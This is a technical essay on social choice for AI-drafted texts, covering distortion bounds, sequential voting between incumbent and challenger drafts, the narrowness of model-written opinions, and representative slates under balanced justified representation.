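If a model that drafts a compromise between two people's views replaced the bargaining pair, the proof would carry over only if the draft matched the outcome of ideal bargaining and texts formed a median graph. The second condition seems doubtful for anything richer than a list of separate decisions. For general metric spaces, Fain and colleagues prove an upper bound of 3, which is weaker than the factor of 2 for adopting a random person's ideal. Deliberation is more consistent in that setting, however, because it also keeps the average square of the total distance from people's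 ideals within a constant factor of the best possible, whereas a random person's ideal is occasionally very far from other people's.

### Treating a draft as a prediction of the best text

A group might also ask a model directly for the text that would suit it best, but it then has to decide how much to trust the answer. Adopting the answer without a vote gives a distortion of 1 if it is the best text and unbounded distortion otherwise. Adding it to the pool like any other text gives a distortion of 3 in both cases.

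Berger, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-Augmented Metric Distortion via (p,q)-Veto Core*, work out the options in between. Their algorithm receives everybody's rankings and a prediction of which alternative is best. It gives the predicted alternative extra weight in a veto procedure related to Plurality Veto. A parameter δ, from 0 up to but not including 1, controls how much the algorithm trusts the prediction:

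$$\text{right prediction: }\frac{3-\delta}{1+\delta}\qquad\qquad\text{wrong prediction: }\frac{3+\delta}{1-\delta}$$

| δ | Distortion if the prediction is right | Distortion if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 1.67 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 19 |

No deterministic rule can improve on this trade-off. The bound for wrong predictions holds however bad the prediction is. Berger and colleagues also give a bound that grows gradually with the prediction's error, so a draft nearly as good as the best text still helps.

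The predicted alternative must be in the pool, and the prediction is correct if that alternative is the best text there. If it is also the best text in the universe, the coverage loss is 1 and the table gives the total loss. But a draft can easily be the best of ten mediocre ones, and then the group loses a factor of ρ even though the prediction is correct and the distortion is low. People's rankings of the pool can't reveal this loss, because they cover only the texts in it.

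Predictions help less with deterministic rules that maximize utility. In *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025), the rule receives rankings and a prediction of everyone's utilities. Suppose it also knows each person's true utilities for their top k alternatives. If its distortion stays finite when the prediction is wrong, then its distortion when the prediction is right is at least of order m/2^k, where m is the number of alternatives. With 10,000 texts and five true values per person, this bound is on the order of 300. Some other problems allow rules that avoid the trade-off altogether. *Optimal Metric Distortion for Learning-Augmented Matching on the Line* (2026) achieves a distortion of 1 with a right prediction and 3 with a wrong one, but for matching points on a line, which is quite different from choosing a text.

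### How narrow model-written opinions are

Researchers can't measure coverage loss directly because nobody knows the best unwritten text, but they can measure whether models leave out views that people express.

The most direct evidence on contested questions comes from *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 1,039 essays by invited writers in 195 *New York Times* debates with five language models' answers to the same questions. When each model contributed one representative argument per debate, 3.4% of the arguments were made by no other model. In same-sized samples of human essays from a debate, 65.3% of essays had a main argument that no other essay shared. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility, an argument that only two of the nine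 human writers made.

Asking each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible raised the share of unique arguments considerably, to between 45% and 82% depending on the model. But a typical model's essays still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments, and many of their additional arguments matched none that a human writer had made. Together, the five models' essays covered 73.9% of the human arguments, including 98.1% of those that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made.

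These numbers probably overstate the difference between models and the general public, because editors tend to invite contributors who disagree. They also measure differences in arguments, not in welfare. One of the missed essays in the cleanliness debate was about religious purification rituals, and leaving it out may do very little harm if the aim is one statement that everybody can accept. The omission matters more for a slate, where the essay's supporters might deserve a statement of their own. Missing views increase F in the bound for Plurality Veto, since some people are then far from even their favourite text.

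Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the responses of 21 models to everyday requests. People differed widely in whether they preferred responses with secular or traditional values, and with an emphasis on self-expression or on "survival" (economic and physical security). The models leaned heavily towards secular values and self-expression. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled responses included a traditional one, and 30% included one with survival values. (The paper's main text is less stark and puts the share of sets without such a response at 60–80%.)

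If every prompt had the same chance of producing a traditional response, the 15% would mean a chance of about 4% per draw, and it would take 74 draws to get one with 95% probability. In practice the chance surely varies, so some prompts would need far more. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's word choices more random, didn't reliably help. Changing the request can be far more effective than drawing more often. Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single answer raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. When Zhang and colleagues trained models towards particular values, such sets worked much better than responses sampled separately from 21 different models.

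The best-known claim about narrow output, from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), rests on weaker evidence. According to *The One-Word Census* (2026), that study found repetition within each model and even stronger similarity between models across 26,000 open-ended queries. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that the study has no human baseline and that its similarity threshold is too easy to exceed. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas exceed it, but the original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some effect remains.

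Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. The responses contained 37 different comparisons in all. Most were rare, and 26 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. This fits the result of Zhang and colleagues. The models can produce unusual answers but seldom do when they give only one.

If the narrowness comes from default behaviour, developers may be able to remove it, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title. It measures diversity by the probability that two independent responses to one prompt are the same, and compares that with the same probability in the target population. Matching the population's probability would not guarantee good coverage, since a model can vary as much as people do and still omit views that people would express.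 Combining methods may also help, since *More Is Not More* (2026) finds that different ways of organising several simulated speakers produce largely non-overlapping sets of opinions.

An unusual text may still not be selected after it is generated. Kim and colleagues found that evaluators of human preference favoured common arguments and preferred model-written essays to human ones. If a similar evaluator picks the winner from a varied pool, it may discard the texts that made the pool varied, and the group would lose the coverage it had gained.

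## Drafts that arrive one after another

So far, the pool was complete before anyone voted. In editing, drafts usually arrive one at a time, and the group compares each one with the current version and keeps one of the two before the next arrives. A model can keep writing drafts for as long as people are willing to vote, so it matters whether the loss grows with the number of drafts.

Fujii and colleagues study this question for costs that are distances, and Ghasemi and colleagues independently study it for both distances and utilities. Neither paper is about language models. Fujii and colleagues have laws and elections in mind, such as the Roman Republic's votes on whether to accept a proposed law or keep the old one. Ghasemi and colleagues use the example of a committee that interviews job applicants one at a time.

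### The incumbent and the challenger

In both papers, the voters stay the same while the alternatives arrive one by one. The first alternative starts as the winner. In every later round, a *challenger* arrives and a rule chooses between it and the *incumbent*, the winner of the previous round. Fujii and colleagues want low distortion after every round, measured against the best alternative that has arrived so far.

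What people report and what the rule may do both vary. With *partial information*, people say only whether they prefer the incumbent or the challenger. With *full information*, they rank everything that has arrived. The rule either must choose between the incumbent and the challenger or may also return to an alternative it rejected earlier.

### How majority voting drifts

The obvious procedure is a majority vote between the current draft and each new one. A single vote has a distortion of at most 3, but distortion can accumulate over successive votes and can reach 2T − 1 after T drafts.

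In one example, half of a large group is at position 0 on a line and the other half is at position 1. The drafts arrive at 0, 2, −2, 4, −4 and so on. Anyone equally far from two drafts votes for the newer one. One extra person is equally far from every draft and so always votes for the newer one.

| Draft | Position | Distance from people at 0 | Distance from people at 1 | Cost relative to draft 1 |
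|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 19 |

When draft 2 arrives, the people at 1 are indifferent and vote for it, the people at 0 vote against it, and the extra person breaks the tie in its favor. When draft 3 arrives, the two halves swap roles. Every replacement moves the text two units further from half of the group and no closer to anyone. After ten drafts, the winner's total distance from the group is 19 times that of the first draft (the extra person's distance is negligible in a large group). The effect would be the same if the indifferent half very slightly preferred the newer draft. An editor could produce a similar pattern by adding sentences that one half of the group mildly likes and the other half strongly dislikes, alternating between the halves.

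From draft 3 onwards, everyone except the extra person prefers draft 1 to the current winner. A single vote between the two would show this, but the procedure never includes that vote.

Majority voting has a distortion of at most 2T − 1. A chain of at most T − 1 majority votes connects the winner to any other draft, and each vote in the chain adds at most 2 to the distortion.

### Requiring more than a majority

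A rule that favours the current draft slows this drift. Suppose a new draft replaces the current one only if at most 5% of people prefer the current one. After ten replacements, at most 50% of people have opposed even one. The rest preferred the new draft each time, so they prefer the newest draft to the oldest. Ten replacements therefore add no more to the bound than one ordinary majority vote.

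But a strict threshold can reject an excellent draft. If slightly more than 5% of people prefer the current draft, the rule keeps it even if everyone else would be far better off with the new one. This single rejection can make the result worse by a factor of about 39. A looser threshold reduces this loss but lets the drift build up faster. Fujii and colleagues balance the two effects by tightening the threshold over time. In round t, the challenger wins if at most a share 1/(4√t) of people prefer the incumbent, so by round 25 it needs the support of 95%. Under this rule, the distortion is at most 12√t − 3.

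| Drafts so far | Majority voting | Threshold rule, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 35 |
| 34 | 67 | 67 |
| 100 | 199 | 117 |
| 1,000 | 1,999 | 376 |

The threshold rule has a better guarantee than majority voting only from the 34th draft onward, although its true worst case may be lower than the proven bound. For a shorter series of edits, there is no proven reason to prefer it.

With partial information, no deterministic rule can do better than order √T. Suppose ten people consider 91 drafts, and in every round nine prefer the new draft while one objects, with the ten taking turns as the objector. If the rule accepts every draft, the nine may have been indifferent each time while the draft moved two units further away from the objector. Everyone is then at distance 19 from the last draft and 1 from the first, a ratio of 19. If the rule rejects a draft, that draft may have been perfect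 for its nine supporters, and the ratio is again 19. The votes are identical in both cases. Being able to return to an earlier draft doesn't help, because when the rejected draft was the good one, all the earlier drafts may be equally bad.

### Following one randomly chosen person

Random choice can remove the dependence on T, but only if the rule uses it in the right way. Under *random dictatorship*, where a randomly chosen person decides, the distortion still grows to almost 2T − 1 if the rule draws a new person each round. Suppose 999 people and the first draft are at 0, all later drafts are at 2, and one person at 1 is indifferent between the first draft and the later ones. If the rule ever picks that person, the text moves to 2 and stays there, because no later draft is at 0. Over ten drafts this happens less than 1% of the time, but the outcome is so much worse for the group that the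 expected distortion rises to 18.9.

*Persistent* random dictatorship draws one person at the start and follows that person's choice in every round. Because preferences are transitive, the current draft is always this person's favourite so far. The expected distortion is at most 3 if the drafts don't depend on earlier winners, and at most 5 if they do. With partial information, no randomised rule can guarantee less in either case.

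Fujii and colleagues describe the two cases as an *oblivious adversary*, who chooses the drafts without seeing earlier winners, and an *adaptive adversary*, who sees them and can work out who the dictator is. Suppose there are 100 people, each at distance 2 from everyone else, and the first draft is at distance 4 from all of them. The adaptive adversary then writes one draft for each person, at a distance just under 3 from that person and just under 5 from the others. Only the draft written for the dictator replaces the first one, which reveals who the dictator is. Finally, the adversary offers a draft at distance 3 from the dictator and 1 from everyone else. The dictator keeps their current draft because it is slightly closer to them. The total distance from all 100 people is about 498 for that draft and 102 for the new one, a ratio of 4.9.

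These bounds are averages over the random draw. If 2% of the group holds an extreme view, the group gets an extremist's favourite draft 2% of the time, which may be hard to accept for a document that everyone has to live with.

### Why full rankings and earlier drafts matter

If people rank all the drafts, even a deterministic rule that can't return to earlier ones achieves a constant distortion of 2 + √5, about 4.236. The rule keeps its current draft as long as, for every other draft x, either at least 38.2% of people prefer the current draft to x, or at least 38.2% prefer it to some third draft y that at least 61.8% prefer to x. Fujii et al. and Ghasemi et al. both prove that if a new draft makes the current one fail this test, the new draft itself passes, so the rule can safely switch to it. In the example with positions 0, 2, −2 and so on, this rule never leaves the first draft.

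Fujii and colleagues also prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 4.236 without returning to earlier drafts. If the rule may return to them, it can run the best static rule again after every arrival, which lowers the bound to 3. The static rule Plurality Veto sometimes elects a draft that was rejected earlier. Suppose two people rank three drafts a, b, c; four rank them b, c, a; and three rank them c, a, b. If a and b arrive first, a wins by five votes to four. Once c arrives, Plurality Veto elects b, which is no longer available if the group discards losing drafts.

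| Best possible metric distortion | Votes on incumbent and challenger only | Full rankings, rejected drafts discarded | Full rankings, rejected drafts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic rule | order √T | 4.236 | 3 |
| Randomised, drafts may depend on earlier winners | 5 | between 3 and 4.236 | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |
| Randomised, drafts don't depend on earlier winners | 3 | 3 | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

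When people vote only between the incumbent and the challenger, the guarantee is the same whether or not the rule may return to earlier drafts. Keeping old drafts does not improve this guarantee unless people also compare them with the new ones.

These comparisons are practical for a short series. If each person places every new draft in their existing ranking by binary search, ten drafts take at most 25 comparisons per person, compared with nine for majority votes between the incumbent and each challenger. The extra comparisons improve the distortion guarantee from 19 under majority voting to 3. For 100 drafts, ranking takes up to 573 comparisons per person and voting takes 99, so a model would probably have to predict most of the answers.

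### When people have utilities

The deterministic results are much worse for utilities. Ghasemi and colleagues assume that each person's utilities sum to one over the whole list, that people rank everything that has arrived, and that rejected drafts cannot be chosen later. With n people and m drafts, the best possible distortion is of order mn when n is a power of two and m is at least log₂ n + 2. If the rule can choose from all the drafts at the end, plurality guarantees distortion of at most m².

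Suppose 1,024 people consider 12 drafts. The first two drafts split the group evenly, and the rule picks one of them. Each later draft becomes the favourite of half of the current winner's remaining supporters and the last choice of everyone else. Whether or not the rule switches, its winner has half as many supporters as before. After 11 drafts, the winner is the favourite of only one person. The last draft becomes that person's new favourite, and the rule has to switch to it because the old winner may now be worth nothing to anyone. The draft that lost the first vote is still the favourite of 512 people. Its welfare may be 682 while the winner's is 1/12, a ratio of about 8,200. If the group had kept all 12 drafts, plurality would have guaranteed a ratio of at most 144. Full rankings don't prevent the larger ratio here, because the group has already discarded the good draft.

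Randomised rules do much better because of a property that Ghasemi and colleagues call *regularity*. A static rule is regular if adding an alternative never raises the chance that the rule picks any of the existing ones. Random dictatorship is regular. Suppose draft A is the favourite of 40 out of 100 people, and a new draft wins over ten of those 40. A's chance of winning falls from 40% to 30%. If A is the incumbent, a sequential rule can reproduce this by keeping A with probability 30/40 = 75% and otherwise switching to the new draft. Doing the same for every possible incumbent gives each draft the same chance as under the static rule, so the expected distortion is also the same. Without regularity, an existing draft might have to become more likely, and the sequential rule would sometimes have to return to a draft it had already rejected.

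For utilities, Ghasemi and colleagues apply this conversion to the *Harmonic rule*. Half the time, this rule picks a draft uniformly at random. Otherwise it picks one with probability proportional to its score, where a draft gets 1 point from each person who ranks it first, 1/2 from each who ranks it second, 1/3 for third, and so on. A new draft can only move existing ones down the rankings, so the rule is regular. Its distortion is at most of order √(m log m), close to the best static order of √m. The extra factor of √(log m) is about 3 for 10,000 drafts.

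Random dictatorship is a poor choice here, although it does well with distances. According to *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), its distortion for utilities is of order m^1.5. For 100 drafts that is about 1,000, compared with about 21 for the Harmonic rule, ignoring constants. The stable-lottery rule reaches order √m in the static setting, but it isn't regular for every choice of stable lotteries. Nobody knows whether some choice would make it regular, or whether another sequential rule can reach √m.

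### When the results apply to an editing loop

The distance bounds apply to a loop in which a model writes each new draft only if the same people vote in every round and their opinions don't change as they read and discuss the drafts. A single metric must also describe everyone's distance from every draft. The utility bounds require each person's utilities to sum to one over all the drafts, including those that haven't arrived yet, so these bounds are hard to interpret if the group stops early. Neither set of bounds includes any coverage loss.

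For randomised rules, we also need to know whether the generator counts as an adaptive adversary. It does if its drafts can depend on earlier winners, regardless of intent. Asking a model to improve the current draft is enough, even if the model never sees a vote. Votes between the incumbent and the challenger can also reveal earlier winners to a model that reads them. In *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025), for example, language models revise a proposal over several rounds using participants' feedback and the conversation history. If such a loop used persistent random dictatorship, the applicable bound would be 5.

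The bound of 3 would still hold, however, if people ranked every draft and the generator received all of these rankings but not the winners. The rankings don't depend on which draft the rule currently holds, so they contain no information about the random draw. This exception doesn't cover a model that edits the current version, because the model would need that version as input.

The Harmonic result assumes that the drafts and their order don't depend on the rule's random choices, so it doesn't cover a model that edits the current winner. Deterministic rules avoid this problem because an adversary could predict their winners anyway. Randomised rules that can return to any earlier draft also avoid it, provided they make a fresh random draw each round. This is another reason to keep the earlier drafts in an ordinary editing loop.

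Treating the generator as an adversary is pessimistic. In the bargaining procedure of Fain and colleagues, each new proposal also depends on the current outcome, yet the expected distortion on median graphs is low. They also prove that no alternative is ever better than the outcome for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Majority voting violates this condition by the third draft in the example above. But a model that produces drafts only to win the next vote might behave differently from two people who bargain.

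Mistakes in the votes are a more serious problem for persistent random dictatorship, because it relies on one person's answers. If a model predicts those answers and gets 2% of comparisons wrong, a good draft survives 50 worse challengers only 36% of the time. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) studies random errors with a fixed list of texts. In one version of its model, someone who is three times as far from one text as from another ranks the nearer one higher 90% of the time. With 10,000 texts and a large electorate, the distortion of random dictatorship can then be about 51 instead of 3, while that of the Copeland rule is at most 2. However, Copeland needs people to compare new drafts with old ones.

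A group can also prevent drift by comparing every draft with the same fixed text. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) proposes a mediator, built with language models, that suggests compromise texts to pairs of groups. In the basic model, people join a compromise if they prefer it to a fixed status quo, and the process ends when a majority has joined the same compromise. Small losses can't accumulate, since every draft is compared with the status quo. A majority prefers the final text to the status quo, so its total distance from people's positions is at most three times that of the status quo. This bound doesn't apply to comparisons with the other compromises along the way, one of which might have been much better.

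If everything stays open, the text may never settle. In *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing*, Finanser and Talmon (2025) study a system in which people can propose paragraphs and change their votes at any time. They prove that no rule can always choose the document that best matches people's current votes and also guarantee that the document can reach a final form. They therefore consider rules that require more support as the process goes on, much as the threshold rule does. Unlike the threshold rule, their system keeps each person's latest vote on every paragraph, so a paragraph that failed early can still return if enough people later support it.

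## Representative slates when the model answers every query perfectly

A slate can satisfy people who disagree, because each of them needs only one statement on it that fits. The guarantee that Fish and colleagues prove for slates covers every text in the universe, provided that a model answers both kinds of query exactly. (Their follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, allows for errors and limits the slate's total length instead of the number of statements.)

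There are n people, and the task is to choose k statements from a universe U. Person i has a utility u_i(α) for each statement α. The process starts with only the list of people and the number k, and it learns the rest through the two kinds of query introduced earlier:

- DISC(i, α) returns u_i(α).
- GEN(S, r) returns the statement in U that maximizes the r-th highest utility in the group S.

Each statement expresses a whole viewpoint, and a person's utility for a statement measures how accurately and completely it captures their own. Utilities can be any real numbers, whereas most of the distortion bounds required them to sum to one or come from distances. A slate may contain the same statement more than once, which is reasonable if much of the population has the same opinion.

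### Balanced justified representation

If k statements share the work equally, each of them represents n/k people. A slate satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR) if we can match every person i to a statement ω(i) on it so that two conditions hold. Each statement gets n/k people, rounded up or down, and there is no group S, statement α in U and number θ with

$$|S|\ge \frac{n}{k},\qquad u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta\ \text{ and }\ u_i(\omega(i))<\theta\ \text{ for every } i\in S.$$

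A violation therefore occurs when a group is large enough to deserve a statement, all its members value some statement α at θ or more, and the matching gives each of them a statement they value at less than θ. α can be any statement in the universe.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* uses an example to show why the matching must be balanced. Nine people share an opinion and one holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each side gives everybody something they fully agree with, but a reader would think opinion is evenly split. Such a slate satisfies an older axiom, justified representation, because that axiom lets any number of people share one statement.

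How strictly BJR rules this out depends on k. With ten statements, each person deserves one, so exactly nine statements must express the majority opinion. With two statements, a group needs five people to deserve one. If the slate has one statement for each side, only four members of the majority are assigned the minority's statement, and a violation requires five.

| Statements on the slate | People per statement | Statements that BJR allows for the nine |
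|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 or 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 or 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 |

Rounding can also hurt larger groups. With six people and a slate of four statements, a group needs at least 1.5 people, and therefore two, to be entitled to a statement. Suppose three people share an opinion and each of the other three has a different one. A slate with one statement for the trio and one for each of the others gives half of the population a quarter of the slate. It still satisfies BJR, because the matching leaves only one member of the trio without a suitable statement, and one person is too few to form such a group.

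Some other axioms avoid this by adding up each person's utilities over the whole slate, so that large groups can claim several statements. Fish and colleagues reject that approach because it can favour vague statements. In their example, two people choose two statements. Each person has a specific statement that they value at 3 and the other person values at 0, and both people value each of two bland statements at 2. The bland pair gives each person a total of 4 and the specific pair gives each a total of 3, so the additive axioms rule out the specific pair. BJR allows only the specific pair, since each person alone deserves a statement and can get 3 from one. This seems right for a summary of what people think, where bland statements are of little use, but less convincing for a list of policies that all take effect.

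### Why the threshold is needed

The number θ may look like a needless complication. Why not call it a violation whenever n/k people all prefer some other text to the statements they got? The trouble is that sometimes no slate would pass. Fish and colleagues show this with six people who choose three statements, so that any two people deserve one. The six form two separate trios with the same pattern of utilities, and neither trio values the other's texts at all. This is one of the trios:

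| | Text a | Text b | Text c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Three statements have to cover two trios, so one trio gets at most one statement. If it gets a, persons 2 and 3 both prefer b; if b, persons 3 and 1 both prefer c; and if c, persons 1 and 2 both prefer a. Every slate therefore gives some pair of people a fair complaint. For a closely related condition, even deciding whether an acceptable slate exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

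The threshold removes the complaint because, when persons 2 and 3 ask for b, the highest level they both reach is 1, and person 2 already gets 1 from a. BJR is satisfied if the matching assigns persons 1 and 2 to a. However, the threshold also means that person 2 can't object to getting 1 when b would have given them 2.

### A greedy process and its proof

The process that achieves BJR builds the slate one statement at a time, much like an older rule for electing committees. If n/k is a whole number, it repeats three steps k times:

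1. Call GEN(S, n/k), where S is everyone the process has not yet removed.
2. Add the resulting statement to the slate.
3. Use DISC to find the n/k people in S who value the statement most, match them to it and remove them from S.

Here is a run with six people, two statements and a universe of four texts. Each statement represents three people.

| Text | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve | Flo | Third-highest utility |
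|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 3 |

In the first round, P has the largest third-highest utility, so the process selects it and removes Ann, Ben and Cal. In the second round, the lowest utility among the remaining people, Dee, Eve and Flo, is 0 for P, 3 for Q, 4 for R and 3 for T, so the process selects R. It never selects Q, although Q is the only text that everybody finds at least tolerable.

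The resulting slate always satisfies BJR because, in any group of at least n/k people who all value some text α at θ or more, at least one person is matched to a statement they value at θ or more. The process eventually removes everybody, so there is a first round in which it removes a member of the group, person i. The whole group is still present at the start of that round, so the (n/k)-th highest utility for α among the remaining people is at least θ. The generative query returns the statement that maximizes this number over the universe, so the (n/k)-th highest utility for that statement is also at least θ. The n/k people matched to this statement, including i, therefore all value it at θ or more.

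The proof requires only that α was a possible answer to the query, as every text in the universe was, so nobody needs to write α. This is a large advantage over a voting rule, which can only compare the texts in its pool, but it depends entirely on the assumption that GEN is exact.

A slate of five statements for 100 people takes just five generative queries and at most 300 discriminative ones. The process uses only the order of the utilities, so stretching everyone's rating scale in the same way doesn't change the result. But it does compare ratings between people, so if Ann calls a text "excellent" when Ben would call an equally good match "good", both the process and BJR treat them differently.

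### When a query can't include everybody

The first generative query concerns all n people, so its prompt has to describe all of them. Fish and colleagues estimate that each description can easily take hundreds of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At 500 tokens each, describing a million people would take 500 million tokens. Asking about smaller groups and combining the answers does not work for arbitrary preferences.

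If queries are limited to groups slightly smaller than n/k, no number of them can guarantee a representative slate. With n = 100 people and k = 5 statements, a group of 20 deserves a statement. Suppose each query can include at most 16 people. Everyone approves one popular text, but for every possible group of up to 16 people, there is also a niche text that only they approve. That niche text is a perfectly correct answer to a query about the group, because all the members approve it and no text can do better. The process may therefore receive only niche texts. Any five of them satisfy at most 80 people, so at least 20 get no statement they approve, even though they all approve the popular text. The same argument works for queries on up to (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people.

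Queries on groups of n/k people are enough in principle. To find the best statement for any 20 of the 100 people, one can query every group of 20 and use discriminative queries to identify the best answer. But that means querying about 5 × 10²⁰ groups.

Larger queries don't avoid this explosion either. Even if each query includes n/8 people, no process can guarantee BJR with fewer than

$$\frac{2}{k}\,e^{\,n/(12k)}$$

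generative queries, however many discriminative ones it makes. For slates of up to six statements, the previous result already excludes queries of this size. The new bound matters for longer slates, where n/8 people can be more than a group needs. For ten statements it gives:

| People | Size of a group that deserves a statement | People per query | Generative queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 125 | at least 830 |
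| 2,000 | 200 | 250 | at least 3.5 million |
| 4,000 | 400 | 500 | at least 60 trillion |

The proof again uses niche texts to keep popular ones from appearing. With 1,000 people and ten statements, it assigns each person one of five colours at random. Each colour has about 200 people, who all approve a popular text that nobody else approves. Every group of 50 people also has its own niche texts. A query on 125 people includes about 25 of each colour, so a popular text has about 25 approvals there, while a niche text can have 50. A popular text appears only if the query includes more than 50 people of one colour. The process can't arrange this, because no answer reveals the colours until a popular text appears. If it ends up with ten niche texts, they satisfy at most 500 people. Of the 500 or more who remain, at least 100 must share a colour and so approve the same popular text.

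### When random samples are enough

These examples need implausibly many niche texts, one for every small set of people, however little they have in common. Real opinions have more structure than that, which Fish and colleagues measure with the *VC dimension*, a concept from learning theory. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest group of people in which, for every subset, there is a text that exactly that subset values at or above some threshold.

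For example, suppose people and texts are points on a line, and utility falls with distance. For two people, there are texts that suit only the first, only the second, both, or neither. For three people, any text that suits the outer two also suits the one in the middle, so d is 2. If opinions vary along three dimensions, d is 4. For texts of w English words, d is at most about 20w, or roughly 1,000 for 50 words, because there are only so many texts of that length.

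When d is finite, each generative query needs only a random sample of people. With five statements, each round of the modified process draws a sample, discards anyone removed in earlier rounds, and asks for the text that maximizes the utility reached by 19% of the original sample. It then uses discriminative queries on everyone who remains and removes those who value the text most, a group equal to 18% of the original population. After five rounds, the 10% of people who are left fill the remaining places in the matching.

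The sample must be large enough that, for every text and every threshold at once, the share of supporters in the sample is within one percentage point of the share in the population. Accuracy for a single text would not be enough, because the query returns the text that does best in the sample, and with unlimited niche texts that would be one that suits only the sampled people. A finite VC dimension limits this overfitting.

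The proof is then almost the same as before. If 20% of the population values α at θ or more, at least 19% of the sample does too. The query returns a text that 19% of the sample, and so at least 18% of the population, values at θ or more. Everyone the process removes in that round gets θ or more. The process must remove someone from any group of 20%, since only 10% of the population is left at the end.

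The sample size in the proof is

$$16\,C\,k^4\left(d+\log\frac{k}{\eta}\right)$$

where η is the permitted probability of failure and C is a constant. It doesn't depend on n, so in principle the process could serve an entire country with prompts of a fixed length. Fish and colleagues leave C unspecified, however, and the numbers are large even without it. For η = 1% they are:

| Statements on the slate | Sample size divided by C, d = 4 | Sample size divided by C, d = 1,000 |
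|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,400 | 257,000 |
| 5 | 102,000 | 10 million |
| 10 | 1.7 million | 161 million |

One step of the proof requires C to be at least 32, so five statements with d = 4 would need more than three million people per query. The process includes everybody if the population is less than twice the sample size, so for any ordinary survey the theorem doesn't reduce the number of people per query. Much smaller samples may well work in practice, but the proof doesn't establish how small they can be. The number of discriminative queries also still grows with the population, and is about 3.2 million for five statements and a million people.

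There are also topics for which d is large. If the question is who should receive a grant, a statement can name any ten applicants, and each applicant may care only about being on the list. A statement can then suit almost any small set of people and nobody else. This seems far less likely for opinions on abortion or climate policy.

Another approach needs far smaller samples but gives a weaker guarantee. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) consider a chatbot that simulates several people's views before it answers a contentious question. They argue that generative queries are too slow for a chatbot because they take many calls to a language model. Their method instead selects k people whose simulated responses represent the population. It assumes that each person and each response has a vector of length 1, that a person's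 reward for a response is the inner product of the two vectors, and that each person has an ideal response whose vector equals their own.

Under these assumptions, a random sample of

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2kN}{\eta}$$

people is enough for a population of N. For ten responses, 300 million people, ε = 5% and η = 1%, that is about 5,400. The axiom of Kraiczy and colleagues also gives a group with twice the required size a claim to two responses, so it would reject the slate above in which half of the population got one statement out of four.

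The guarantee for the whole population is loose, though. With ten responses, a group now needs 15% of the population instead of 10% to claim one. If all its members would get a reward of 0.98 from some response, the theorem guarantees only about 0.70, and for rewards of 0.71 or less it guarantees nothing. The comparison also covers only the ideal responses of people in the population, so it excludes good texts that are nobody's ideal, such as the unwritten compromise in the earlier example with 100 people.

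### BJR does not bound distortion

BJR limits how many people in a large, cohesive group a slate can leave unrepresented, but not how much welfare the slate loses. A small example, which is not from the literature, shows the difference. There are 100 people, and the slate has one statement. Statement A gives 99 people a utility of 1 and the last person 0. Statement B gives the last person 1 and everyone else 0.

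The slate {B} satisfies BJR. With k = 1, only a group of all 100 people is large enough to deserve a statement. No text gives all of them a utility above 0, and B gives nobody less than 0. Yet B has a welfare of 1 and A has 99, so {B} has 1/99 of the achievable welfare. With n people, the achievable welfare is n − 1 times that of {B}, and this ratio grows without limit as n increases.

The greedy process can choose B. Its only query maximizes the lowest utility, and A and B tie at 0. The proof that the process satisfies BJR works for any way of breaking ties, so ties could be broken in favour of higher total welfare, and the process would then choose A. But if B is worth 0.01 to each of the 99, there is no tie and the process must choose B, which has about a fiftieth of A's welfare. The slate {A} would satisfy BJR here too. In the run with Ann and the others, replacing R with T would also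 have satisfied BJR, and would have raised the total utility of the matched statements from 42 to 44.

A longer slate narrows the gap in one respect. Suppose people either approve a text or don't, and 99 of 100 approve A. A slate of five violates BJR if 20 of those 99 are matched to statements they don't approve. So at least 80 people must be matched to something they approve, compared with 99 if the slate consisted of five copies of A. In general, if a share p of the people approves some text, BJR leaves fewer than n/k of them unsatisfied, which is a useful welfare guarantee when p is well above 1/k. But BJR gives no bound relative to the best slate. In the earlier example where no statement has more than 19 supporters, five texts could satisfy up to 95 people, yet a slate that satisfies nobody still meets BJR.

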